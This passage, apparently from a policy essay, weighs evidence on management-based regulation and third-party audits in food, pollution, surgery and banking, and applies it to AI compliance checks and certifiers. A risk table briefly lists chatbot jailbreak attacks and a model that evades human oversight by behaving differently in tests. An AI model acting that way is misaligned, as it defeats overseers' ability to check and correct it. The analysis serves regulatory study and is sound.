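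Inspections can also change how firms behave. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that plants cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. But that law mostly sets conventional pollution rules, so the result does not show that inspectors can judge the quality of a plan. The meat programme suggests that judging plans is harder.

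Whether a plan changes anything may depend on management's commitment. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's study of an EPA programme in which plants committed to police themselves. On average, these plants had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this for plants with clean records but no such evidence for plants with poor records, where the public most needed an improvement.

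A study of paper mills in four countries, described by Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, found that managers ranged from "true believers", who go beyond the law, to "environmental laggards", who resist even their basic legal duties. Coglianese and Nash reviewed four studies of management-based strategies and concluded that these strategies can improve environmental performance, but that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to rely mainly on them for environmental protection.

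A formal management system may contribute little on its own. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management* compares environmental management systems to a novelist's word processor. Good novelists use one, but their books are good because of their skill and motivation. A company certified to ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, may likewise have been well managed before it applied.

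### The case for applying this approach to AI

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), argue that AI should be regulated mainly through management-based regulation, which requires companies to manage their own risks. They compare fixed rules to guardrails on a road and argue that AI has too many different uses for this approach. A regulator would have to know in advance how a cancer detector, a chatbot and a self-driving car should each behave, and revise the rules whenever the technology changed. They compare management-based regulation to a leash, which allows movement but requires someone to hold it. The company would have to look for possible failures, test for them, respond to what it found and document the process.

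They read Article 9 of the AI Act this way, although the Act also contains guardrails, such as its list of banned practices. The NIST framework follows the same cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. Coglianese and Lazer's theory favours management-based rules for AI if AI systems vary greatly and their harms are hard to measure.

Coglianese and Crum use a 2018 crash to show how planning might prevent harm. A self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was or whether she would cross the car's path. They suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. The hazard was foreseeable, and engineers could have tested for it on a closed track.

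Requiring companies to manage their own risks might prevent harm that a fixed rule can miss. If a regulator bans the use of race as an input, an AI system can still discriminate through postcodes, which often correlate with race. A company may be more likely to discover this if it has to look for unfair results than if it only has to delete a column from its data.

Coglianese and Crum write that good results are "never guaranteed" and that, without continuing oversight, firms may produce plans only as a formality. Their main evidence that management-based rules reduce risk is Bennear's study of factories and Minor and Parrett's study of juice, and they cite no measured reduction in harm from AI.

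Even in other fields, the evidence covers a rule's early years better than its later ones. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese writes that long-term effectiveness "remains less clear" and that a firm's rigour can fade. A team may take an impact assessment seriously in the first year and treat it as a routine form by the fifth. Automated checks could help by repeating the same measurement indefinitely, but they could also hide a loss of rigour, because software can keep returning a pass after people have stopped thinking about the risk.

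### Which AI risks resemble juice

Juice makers know the hazard, have a treatment that works and can measure its effect. Some AI risks come close to meeting these conditions, while others are very different. The entries below are judgements, and better tests or controls could change them.

| AI risk | Can the firm measure it? | Does it have a control that works? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gets worse after a change to its search index | Yes, with a good set of test questions | Yes, it can restore the old index |
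| Personal data appears in logs | Mostly, although scanners make mistakes | Mostly, it can remove the data before storing the logs |
| A car fails to recognise pedestrians at night | Largely, through track and road tests | Partly, through better sensors, software and limits on where it drives |
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects applicants | Partly, because nobody sees how they would have done | Partly, through better data and human review |
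| Attackers trick a chatbot into breaking its rules | Partly, for known types of attack | Partly, because new attacks may succeed |
| A model evades human oversight | Poorly, because it may behave differently in tests | None with a proven effect comparable to heating juice |

The first two risks suit automated checks well. For example, a duty to monitor the search index of Paul and Nandy's advice chatbot would probably prevent some wrong answers to customers.

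Food safety is a poorer comparison for attacks on chatbots because attackers, unlike bacteria, study the restrictions and look for ways around them. A chatbot provider therefore has no equivalent of pasteurisation that it can apply once and rely on.

Requiring companies to manage the risk of losing control of a model may still be worthwhile. It can force them to search for warning signs, restrict what the model can access and decide in advance when to shut it down. Coglianese and Lazer note that management-based regulation does not need to be perfect if the alternatives are no better. Still, evidence that juice makers prevented illnesses by controlling a familiar hazard is only weak evidence that a developer's plan will control a model that hides its behaviour. A pass on such a plan should count as little more than evidence that the developer has considered the risk.

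The hiring tool falls in between. The provider may find unfairness by comparing rejection rates across groups and reviewing some rejected CVs, but a fix for one group may create new errors for another. The benefits of requiring the provider to manage this risk depend heavily on how thoroughly it looks for problems, which is the part of the process an outside inspector finds hardest to judge.

Where a control is known to work, lawmakers can also require it directly. Coglianese and Crum accept such rules alongside management duties. For example, a regulation might require a chatbot to provide crisis hotline information when a user asks how to harm themselves. The juice rule combined the two approaches by making firms study their own hazards and setting a minimum result for the most dangerous one. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties lack such a minimum, but harmonised standards could supply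 one for the risks that companies can measure.

### How researchers could find out

Researchers could copy the methods of the factory and juice studies to test whether AI management duties reduce harm, but they would need, among other things, a count of harms comparable to the records of foodborne illness. Coglianese and Crum suggest a central, mandatory system for reporting AI incidents, similar to the anonymous one for aviation safety. Reports of serious incidents under the AI Act could provide part of that count.

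Measuring the AI Act's effect also requires a comparison group. Bennear could compare states with and without planning laws, but the Act's main high-risk duties will start on the same day across the EU. Its exemption for older systems may allow a comparison between hiring tools that have to meet the duties and those that don't. But newer tools may be better or worse for reasons unrelated to the law.

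Comparing providers in Europe with those elsewhere could also understate how much the Act reduces harm. A company that sells the same tool in both places may add the safeguards everywhere, which would benefit people outside the EU too and shrink the measured difference. Bui and Kapon found that the effects of pollution prevention programmes spread in a similar way, mainly between plants in the same industry.

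## When formal controls separate from practice

Checks reduce harm only if firms act on the results, and some of the Massachusetts plants that had to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals carried out none of the projects they had planned. Sociologists have been asking since the 1970s why organisations set up controls and then work around them.

### Why organisations shield daily work from their own rules

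In the classic explanation, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures because governments, professions and the public expect a proper organisation to have them. Meeting that expectation brings legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the work improves. Earlier theories held that organisations have these structures because they help to coordinate the work.

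The expected structure can then interfere with the work. A government curriculum may be wrong for the pupils in a particular class, and different outsiders may expect incompatible things. An organisation could refuse to conform, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that its rules don't fit the work, or promise reform, but each of these reduces its support. Meyer and Rowan expected most organisations to keep the structure and let daily work run separately from it, which they called decoupling.

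Decoupling lasts only while nobody looks closely. Managers leave the details to professionals, goals become vague, and the organisation avoids collecting data that could embarrass it. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients", so they can point to treatments without counting cures. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards often help by accepting credentials at face value, because that is more stable than relying on inspection.

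Formal controls can separate from practice without dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan describe staff who trust one another and work hard to keep things running. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons, some unintentionally. At an AI provider, the compliance team might buy a check bundle to win a contract while the engineers continue their own tests, without anyone having decided to keep the two apart.

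Meyer and Rowan offered a theory and illustrations but no measurements. Westphal and Zajac later measured a gap between formal controls and practice in corporate finance. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large US companies were under pressure to show that they controlled their managers, and some adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Over six years, some of these companies bought the shares, while others kept the programme largely as a symbol.

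The theory predicts less decoupling where customers can easily judge the product. Shoppers soon notice when a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, but job applicants cannot see that a hiring tool ranked them wrongly. The hiring tool's provider can therefore gain a good deal from a convincing compliance file and lose little if the tool is poor.

### Broken rules and useless rules

Most research after Meyer and Rowan looked at rules that organisations adopt and then ignore. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a second kind of decoupling, a gap between means and ends, has become more common and does more damage. The table applies both kinds to a rule that a recruiter must review every CV the software rejects.

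| | Policy-practice decoupling | Means-ends decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Staff don't follow the rule in daily work | Staff follow the rule, but it doesn't bring the intended result |
| Example | Nobody reads the rejected CVs | Recruiters give each CV ten seconds, see the software's score first, and almost always agree with it |
| What the records show | Missing reviews | A complete set of reviews |

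Bromley and Powell link the change to growing demands for accountability, which push organisations to follow their own policies. When it is hard to see what an activity achieves, they expect organisations to develop more complex internal structures, reform endlessly and let resources drift from their main goal. A company that sells a hiring tool might create a fairness committee, build it a dashboard and redesign the dashboard every year, leaving fewer engineers to make the tool fairer.

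### When enforcement makes a rule less useful

Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that the usual remedy for policy-practice decoupling can make means-ends decoupling worse. His argument concerns fields where outsiders struggle to see what firms do, trace causes and measure results, and his examples come from voluntary sustainability labels such as Fairtrade. Firms in these fields may break the rules because they don't understand them or because nobody would notice. The people who run the labels respond with detailed, uniform rules, strong incentives backed by monitoring, and training in approved methods. Compliance rises, partly because auditors know what to look for.

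But a uniform rule deals with one cause among many, ignores local conditions and leaves firms little room to try something better. A ban on child labour, for example, can reduce a poor family's income and with it the children's chances of going to school. A rule that small farmers must join cooperatives can strengthen the local cocoa bosses who exploit them. Wijen took both examples from a report on criticisms of Fairtrade. His paper is conceptual, and he explains how the trade-off could arise without measuring how often it does.

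The trade-off he describes is only between the remedies, so a firm can have both kinds of decoupling at once or neither. He thinks the people who write standards can soften the trade-off by considering the whole system when they choose the main rules, encouraging firms to adopt the goal as their own, and writing special versions for particular settings.

AI regulation could have the same problem. Regulators might find that many providers ignore a general duty to treat users in crisis with care, and replace it with a rule that a chatbot must answer any mention of suicide with a hotline number and end the conversation. Software could check this rule almost perfectly, and most providers would soon comply. But a nurse asking how to treat an overdose would get no answer, and a user who had begun to talk about feeling desperate would be cut off. A rule that requires the hotline number but leaves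 the rest of the reply open, like the one Coglianese and Crum would accept, would do less damage.

Wijen's trade-off is weak where everyone understands the hazard and one remedy, such as heating juice, works everywhere. It is strongest for harms such as unfair hiring, where the right remedy depends on the job, the applicants and the data.

### What happened at plants certified to ISO 14001

The environmental management standard ISO 14001 is useful for studying decoupling because certified plants share the same formal system and researchers have data on their pollution. The standard requires a plant to review its environmental practices, make someone responsible for them and plan how to correct problems. It sets no limit on pollution, and a plant can be certified without showing that its legal compliance has improved.

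Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 US plants regulated under the Clean Air Act, 151 of which were certified by December 2001. For each plant, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance. They estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by about 25 days a year. Their published margin of error implies a range from about 4 to 52 days.

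Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on a simple average and other plants 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. Most of the 25 days therefore comes from the statistical model, which estimates how the certified plants would have behaved without a certificate. The paper also gives 11.4% as the average for all 3,709 plants, which is hard to reconcile with the separate averages. Uncertified plants make up 96% of the sample, so the overall average should be close to 12.5%.

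Another weakness is that Potoski and Prakash treated a plant as certified if it had a certificate by the end of 2001, so some of the months they counted may have come before it was certified. They acknowledge that other voluntary programmes, on which they had no data, may explain part of the effect.

Regulatory violations are also an indirect measure of harm to people. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) used a more direct measure by tracking emissions at more than 3,000 plants. Certified plants reduced their pollution more than the others did.

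Researchers disagree about whether ISO 14001 certification improves environmental performance. In *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, Yin and Schmeidler (2009) list ten earlier studies. Four found an improvement and six found little or no benefit, in some cases because an uncertified management system did just as well.

Differences in how facilities use a standard day to day may explain much of the conflict. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found no significant overall difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified facilities. Certified facilities that had implemented the standard well performed better than their uncertified counterparts, but those that had implemented it poorly did not. A customer could not have told from the certificate alone which facilities had implemented the standard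 well.

Yin and Schmeidler surveyed US certificate holders and found a similar pattern. Plants that used the standard in their daily operations were more likely to report environmental improvements and to say that certification had contributed to them. The same was true of plants that added their own performance goals and tracked progress towards them. The plants reported these improvements themselves, and a manager who worked hard on the standard may be inclined to believe it helped.

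### Who chooses to be certified

Selection is a problem for all these comparisons because plants choose whether to seek a certificate. Suppose that careful plants break the rules on 20 days a year and careless ones on 60, and that certification changes nothing. If 80% of certified plants and 40% of the others are careful, the certified group will average 28 days and the others 44, a 16-day difference that certification did not cause.

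Selection can also hide a real benefit if plants with problems seek certificates to reassure regulators. In Potoski and Prakash's data, plants that were out of compliance about half the time were almost twice as likely to be certified as those that always or never complied. Plants with more inspections were also more likely to be certified. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) concluded from data on US makers of transport equipment that encouraging certification might be an effective policy for large firms. If the benefit depends on the kind of firm, the average result will depend on which firms apply.

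Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for selection by first estimating how likely each plant was to certify, given its size, inspections, past record and emissions. The correction assumes that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to certify. This is debatable, because a plant that emits more may also have more equipment that can break down. The result held without this assumption, but the correction then relies on an assumption about how unmeasured differences between plants are distributed.

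The effect of good implementation is also hard to isolate, since plants that use ISO 14001 every day may simply have better managers. *Organizational Design and Environmental Performance* (Russo and Harrison, 2005) found that US electronics plants had lower emissions where plant managers' pay depended on environmental performance. Having the environmental manager report directly to the plant manager made no difference. Further analysis suggested that emissions shaped how plants were organised, rather than the reverse.

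### Compliance programmes in finance

A decoupled compliance programme can do more harm than having none. MacLean and Behnam (2010) studied a financial services company that kept its formal compliance programme apart from its core business. The programme satisfied outsiders, and their approval protected the company. Employees saw that the programme had little to do with how the company made money and stopped taking it seriously, and misconduct became normal. When the misconduct came to light, the company lost the outside approval too. This is a single case, known because the misconduct was exposed, so it cannot show how often this happens. But the programme may have delayed outside scrutiny, a harm that counting passed checks would not reveal.

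In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to charges over its defences against money laundering. The Department of Justice said that parts of the programme had looked adequate on paper. The bank's automated software scanned transactions for signs of laundering, but the bank had excluded all domestic electronic transfers through the main US clearing network, most cheques and several other types of transaction. From January 2018 to April 2024, the software did not scan about 92% of the bank's transaction volume, worth some $18.3 trillion.

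Regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns, while senior executives insisted on a flat budget. Between 2019 and 2023, three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through accounts at the bank. Throughout that period, the bank would have passed a check of whether its monitoring software was running. A check of the share of transactions scanned would have shown about 8%, but the bank's history suggests that failing a check would not have been enough to make it fix the problem, because it already knew about weaknesses in its monitoring and had not fixed them.

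### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Surgery is a demanding test of whether a check changes practice, because hospitals count deaths and staff want patients to survive. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, antibiotics and the sponge count. Staff go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

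Haynes and colleagues (2009) measured results at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced the checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) did the same for 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial government had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
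| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Could chance explain the fall in deaths? | Very unlikely | Yes |

The Ontario figures are adjusted for differences between patients. Their margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklist could have had a smaller benefit than the near-halving in the first study, but not one that large. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% were real and due to the checklist, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

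One explanation for the difference is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist only on paper. The hospitals themselves reported using it in nearly all operations, but staff can tick a box without doing the check. Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on patient safety, argued in an editorial beside the Ontario study that this was the most likely reason the checklist failed there. Haynes and colleagues tracked what staff did, and found that the share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose from 34% to 57%.

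Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain. In the first study's four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If Ontario's surgeons were already giving antibiotics on time, a checklist reminding them to would have saved few lives, even if everyone used it conscientiously.

The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the same hospitals, or the presence of people collecting data on their operations for the research, could have contributed. The Ontario study covered only the three months before and the three months after each hospital's adoption, which may have been too little time for teams to change how they worked.

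The two studies don't establish which explanation matters most, but they show that reported use can be nearly universal without a measurable change in deaths. AI providers work under less favourable conditions because nobody counts wrongful rejections as carefully as hospitals count deaths.

### Does automation close the gap?

The case for automation is that it relies less on self-reporting, which was the weakness of Ontario's hospital reports. Software can often measure what happened directly. Paul and Nandy's bundle, for example, found that staff were reviewing too few of the chatbot's responses. A company cannot easily claim to have done a review that is missing from its logs. Regular measurement also makes it harder for organizations to avoid inspection in the way Meyer and Rowan describe, because it produces performance data whether or not managers want them. A release pipeline can also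 stop a product without waiting for a manager's decision.

These advantages disappear when the software reads a form someone has filled in. For instance, the GOPAL rule that accepts a declaration that documents have been published would have treated Ontario's reports as proof. Engineers also regain the discretion that automation was supposed to remove if they can override a failed check without giving a reason.

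The case against automation follows from Wijen's trade-off. Software handles concrete, uniform rules best, so a firm that automates will tend to favour them, including some that do little to prevent harm. Automation also produces alerts that staff have to deal with. If a scanner flags 0.3% of the chatbot's responses for personal data, the rate in ETSI's example, then 12,000 responses a day would produce 36 alerts. At five minutes each, they would take an employee three hours a day. If 30 of the 36 are false alarms, the employee soon learns that closing an alert is usually right, and may close one for a real leak because it looks much like the rest.

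Hospitals have seen formal controls separate from practice with prescribing software that warns doctors about dangerous drugs. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings, depending on the study. Many of these overrides were medically sound, which is part of the problem, because doctors who are often right to override a warning learn to dismiss the next one.

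A manager who judges the team by how fast it clears alerts could see excellent figures while personal data kept leaking. Every alert would have a name and a closing time, so practice would match policy. But the team might never find the faulty setting that copied customers' addresses into the logs, because looking for it would take a week, and alerts would pile up in the meantime.

Defenders of automation can answer that nobody would have known about the leaks without the scanner, and that 36 alerts with a common cause help people find that cause. They are right if the alerts reach someone with the time and authority to change the system. An alert sent only to a compliance officer who cannot alter the software will probably be recorded without leading to a fix. The team would have a better target if it grouped alerts by cause and counted the causes removed instead of the alerts closed.

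A company can look for both kinds of decoupling. If staff ignore a rule, the logs won't match the declarations. If they follow a rule that doesn't work, they will close alerts on time, but the error rate in a random sample of real conversations will stay the same. Checking for the second is more expensive because an expert has to read the conversations.

Evidence on the fourth condition also has to include what happened after a check failed, which Paul and Nandy do not report. A provider could record what it changed after each failure and whether the fault came back. If checks failed over a year without ever delaying a release or changing a design, a customer would have good reason to doubt that anyone acted on the failures.

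## Who verifies the evidence

A log of failed checks and repairs should reassure a customer only if it is true, so the fifth condition is that the evidence is accurate and that someone independent confirms it. The AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework assign the job of confirming it to different people, and in nearly every case the company under examination pays them.

### Self-assessment and outside bodies

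Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment for most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating credit. It confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the high-risk requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The Act does not require anyone outside the company to see the documentation before the product goes on sale.

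The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance or infer their emotions. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, they must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. If the high-risk duties applied today, every biometric provider would have to use one, because EN 18286 covers only quality management. As the Commission cites more standards, more of these providers will be able to assess themselves.

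A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, can ask for training data, and returns for periodic audits. The Act requires it to be independent of the provider and bars it from consultancy that would compromise that independence. But the provider may choose any notified body and pays its fees.

| Route | Who checks | Who pays the checker |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most uses in Annex III | The provider's own staff | The provider |
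| AI Act, biometric systems | The provider's own staff or a notified body, depending on the standards applied | The provider |
| AI Act, AI in products under Annex I | Whoever assesses the product under the existing law, often a notified body | The manufacturer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | The company that wants the certificate |
| NIST framework | Nobody, unless the company hires someone | The company |

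Public authorities are the main exception. National market surveillance authorities answer to the state and can demand a provider's documentation after the system is on sale. A provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking its high-risk duties, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. These fines deter false self-assessments mainly among providers that expect an authority to check.

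### Rules for certifiers

Since July 2025, the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. ISO (2025) justifies it by saying that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles matters such as data quality and ethics. According to ISO/IEC (2025), accreditation bodies can use it to assess certifiers' competence and procedures.

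The conflict-of-interest clause in the standard's final draft, which ISO/IEC circulated before publication, barred a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. The certifier also could not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it called them inspections or assessments. It could point out room for improvement during an audit but could not recommend a particular solution. The draft also required auditors to know about AI methods, the relevant law and the client's line of business.

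These rules prevent a certifier from auditing its own advice. The client still chooses and pays the certifier, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes as a potential threat to impartiality. A certifier that refuses too many certificates may lose clients to a more lenient one. No study has measured how often this happens with ISO/IEC 42001, but researchers have measured it in pollution audits with similar safeguards.

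### The audit experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The scheme had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports.

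Few people involved trusted the audit results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, while a full audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $800 to carry out. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the required samples.

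The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, about $900, which covered the cost of a proper audit.
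- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the remeasurements earned more, with fees ranging from about $700 to $1,050.

Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, which the auditors there did not expect. Those auditors had reported that 7% of readings for particulates, the dust and droplets in chimney gas, were over the legal limit, but the remeasurements put 59% over it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

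| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors reported at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings in that range when remeasured | 19% | 14% |
| False passes, all pollutants | 29% of readings | About 5% of readings |

False passes fell by about 80%. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to file. When the researchers reweighted the data to resemble all the plants, the drop was 19 percentage points instead of 23.

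In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firms reported higher pollution at the plants where the client had not chosen them, so the new system did not work by bringing in more honest people. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced most of them as a package. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped.

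About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less (a unit based on how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the research network that supported the work, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The researchers defend the extreme readings, noting that those plants also had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

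The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% under the old system and less than three percentage points higher under the new one, a difference that chance could explain. The cleanup happened at the worst plants, which cut their pollution but stayed above the limit. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because penalties rose with the size of the violation. The regulator usually sent plants slightly over the limit a letter or a citation. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's utilities.

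Judging AI checks by their reported pass rates could be misleading. In Gujarat, a reform that made auditing more honest lowered the reported pass rate, reduced pollution and left the true pass rate about the same. Anyone who saw only the reported figures would have concluded that the reform had made things worse.

The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. They followed the plants for only two years, and the colleges that did the rechecking might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

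### Applying the result to AI

Most providers of high-risk AI will have less outside scrutiny than the Gujarat factories had before the reform, because the factories had to hire an auditor. Providers also have a similar incentive not to report failures. The provider of a hiring tool loses sales if it reports one, and the rejected applicants who would benefit from an honest report aren't its customers.

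AI systems are harder to remeasure in one respect, because two tests of the same chatbot can differ by chance, while two teams that sample the same chimney should get similar readings. If a system withstands 90% of attacks in the long run, two honest runs of 200 attacks each will differ by more than five percentage points about one time in ten. Rechecking can still expose a dishonest tester, because honest errors fall on both sides of the true value, while invented results nearly always favour the client. The Gujarat bonus relied on this difference by averaging each auditor's errors over many readings before setting the fee.

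Reputation might also keep AI certifiers honest without any reform. Duflo and colleagues expect it to work better in markets with a few large audit firms, which have more to lose from a scandal, but they note that recent US history shows even very concentrated markets need oversight. They also suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit complex fields, since a financial auditor, for example, needs time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments would probably suit AI too, because assessors need time to understand a system before they can test it well.

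Regulators could apply the same scheme to notified bodies. Providers would pay a fixed fee into a fund, a public authority would assign the assessor, and another laboratory would repeat a random share of the tests. This would require enough qualified assessors to choose from, and it would not cover the many providers that assess themselves. An authority would have to recheck those self-assessments.

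### Which companies to inspect

An authority that rechecks self-assessments has to decide where to look. The same team studied this with the same regulator, as described in J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants for extra government inspections. These plants were due about three inspections a year, and the regulator could not pick which of them received the extra visits. The chosen plants received more than twice as many inspections as the other 479.

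*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that random inspections raised compliance only slightly and uncovered fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself. When it chose, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Using a model of these choices, the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

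The two studies are compatible. Random assignment helped in the audits because it stopped plants from choosing their auditors, but it helped less in the inspections because the regulator already had some idea of where the worst pollution was. An AI authority with few staff should therefore use its judgement to choose which providers to inspect, perhaps starting with those that have many complaints or implausibly perfect scores.

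An AI authority will need good information to do this, and the Gujarat regulator had poor information. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Automated checks could give an AI authority such information, provided the data are not falsified. The authority might also inspect a small random sample of companies, since otherwise it would never learn about problems at the ones it trusts.

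### Superior ratings before two outbreaks

Food producers in the United States have long hired private auditors to satisfy the shops and manufacturers that buy from them. Congressional investigators examined two cases in which those audits failed badly.

The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut products to other food companies. In 2008 and 2009, salmonella from its products made at least 691 people ill, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). US health officials linked the outbreak to nine deaths. AIB, an auditing firm that the company had hired, had rated its plants in Georgia and Texas "superior". Medical Xpress (2009) reports that salmonella later turned up in the Texas plant too.

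The auditor e-mailed the Georgia plant's manager to give notice of the visit and added, "So we need to get your plant set up for any audit." The chairman of the House subcommittee that investigated the outbreak quoted the e-mail in a statement carried by SooToday. Nestlé's own auditors visited the same plant in 2002 and found that it had no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella. Nestlé audited the plant owner's facilities again in 2006 and rejected the company as a supplier.

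The difference was partly in what each auditor looked for. AIB did a standard audit of manufacturing practices that cost about $1,000, according to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*, while its more thorough audit cost $20,000 to $30,000. The company's own laboratory results would have been more informative than either audit. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors later found that the company's tests had detected salmonella about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008.

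Nestlé also had a reason to want an accurate audit, because it would have put the peanuts into its own products. Its auditors worked for the buyer, which would suffer from a mistake, while AIB worked for the seller. This suggests that an employer buying an AI hiring tool could partly address the problem by commissioning the test itself. But an employer loses little when the tool wrongly rejects a good applicant, so its interests match applicants' interests less closely than Nestlé's matched its customers'.

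In the second case, Jensen Farms in Colorado sold cantaloupes contaminated with listeria. Meat+Poultry's *Third party food safety audits under scrutiny* reports that the 2011 outbreak infected 146 people in 28 states, 30 of whom died. In July 2011, shortly before the outbreak, an auditor gave the farm's packing facility 96 points out of 100 and a "superior" rating. The same firm had also rated it superior a year earlier.

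The cantaloupe farm's high audit score reflected the questions on the auditor's form. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) reports a House committee's finding that the audit covered only basic industry standards and left out the FDA's guidance on safe produce. After the outbreak, the FDA swabbed 39 places in the packing facility and found listeria in 13. Associated Press' *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012) reports that a representative of an auditing company told investigators that audits are not meant to help clients improve their food safety standards. Retailers still often relied on audits to decide whether food was safe.

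According to the committee, the farm bought a piece of used equipment partly on the auditor's recommendation, and the FDA later named that equipment as a probable factor in the contamination. The conflict-of-interest clause in the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 would bar certifiers of AI management systems from giving such advice.

Investigators studied these two companies because people died, so the cases cannot show how often companies with high audit scores have serious hazards. Food may also be unusual in that bacteria are invisible on a tour of the plant, although a visitor cannot see much of what matters in an AI system either. The price of an audit gives a rough idea of whether anyone tested for what a visitor cannot see.

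### The allegations against Delve

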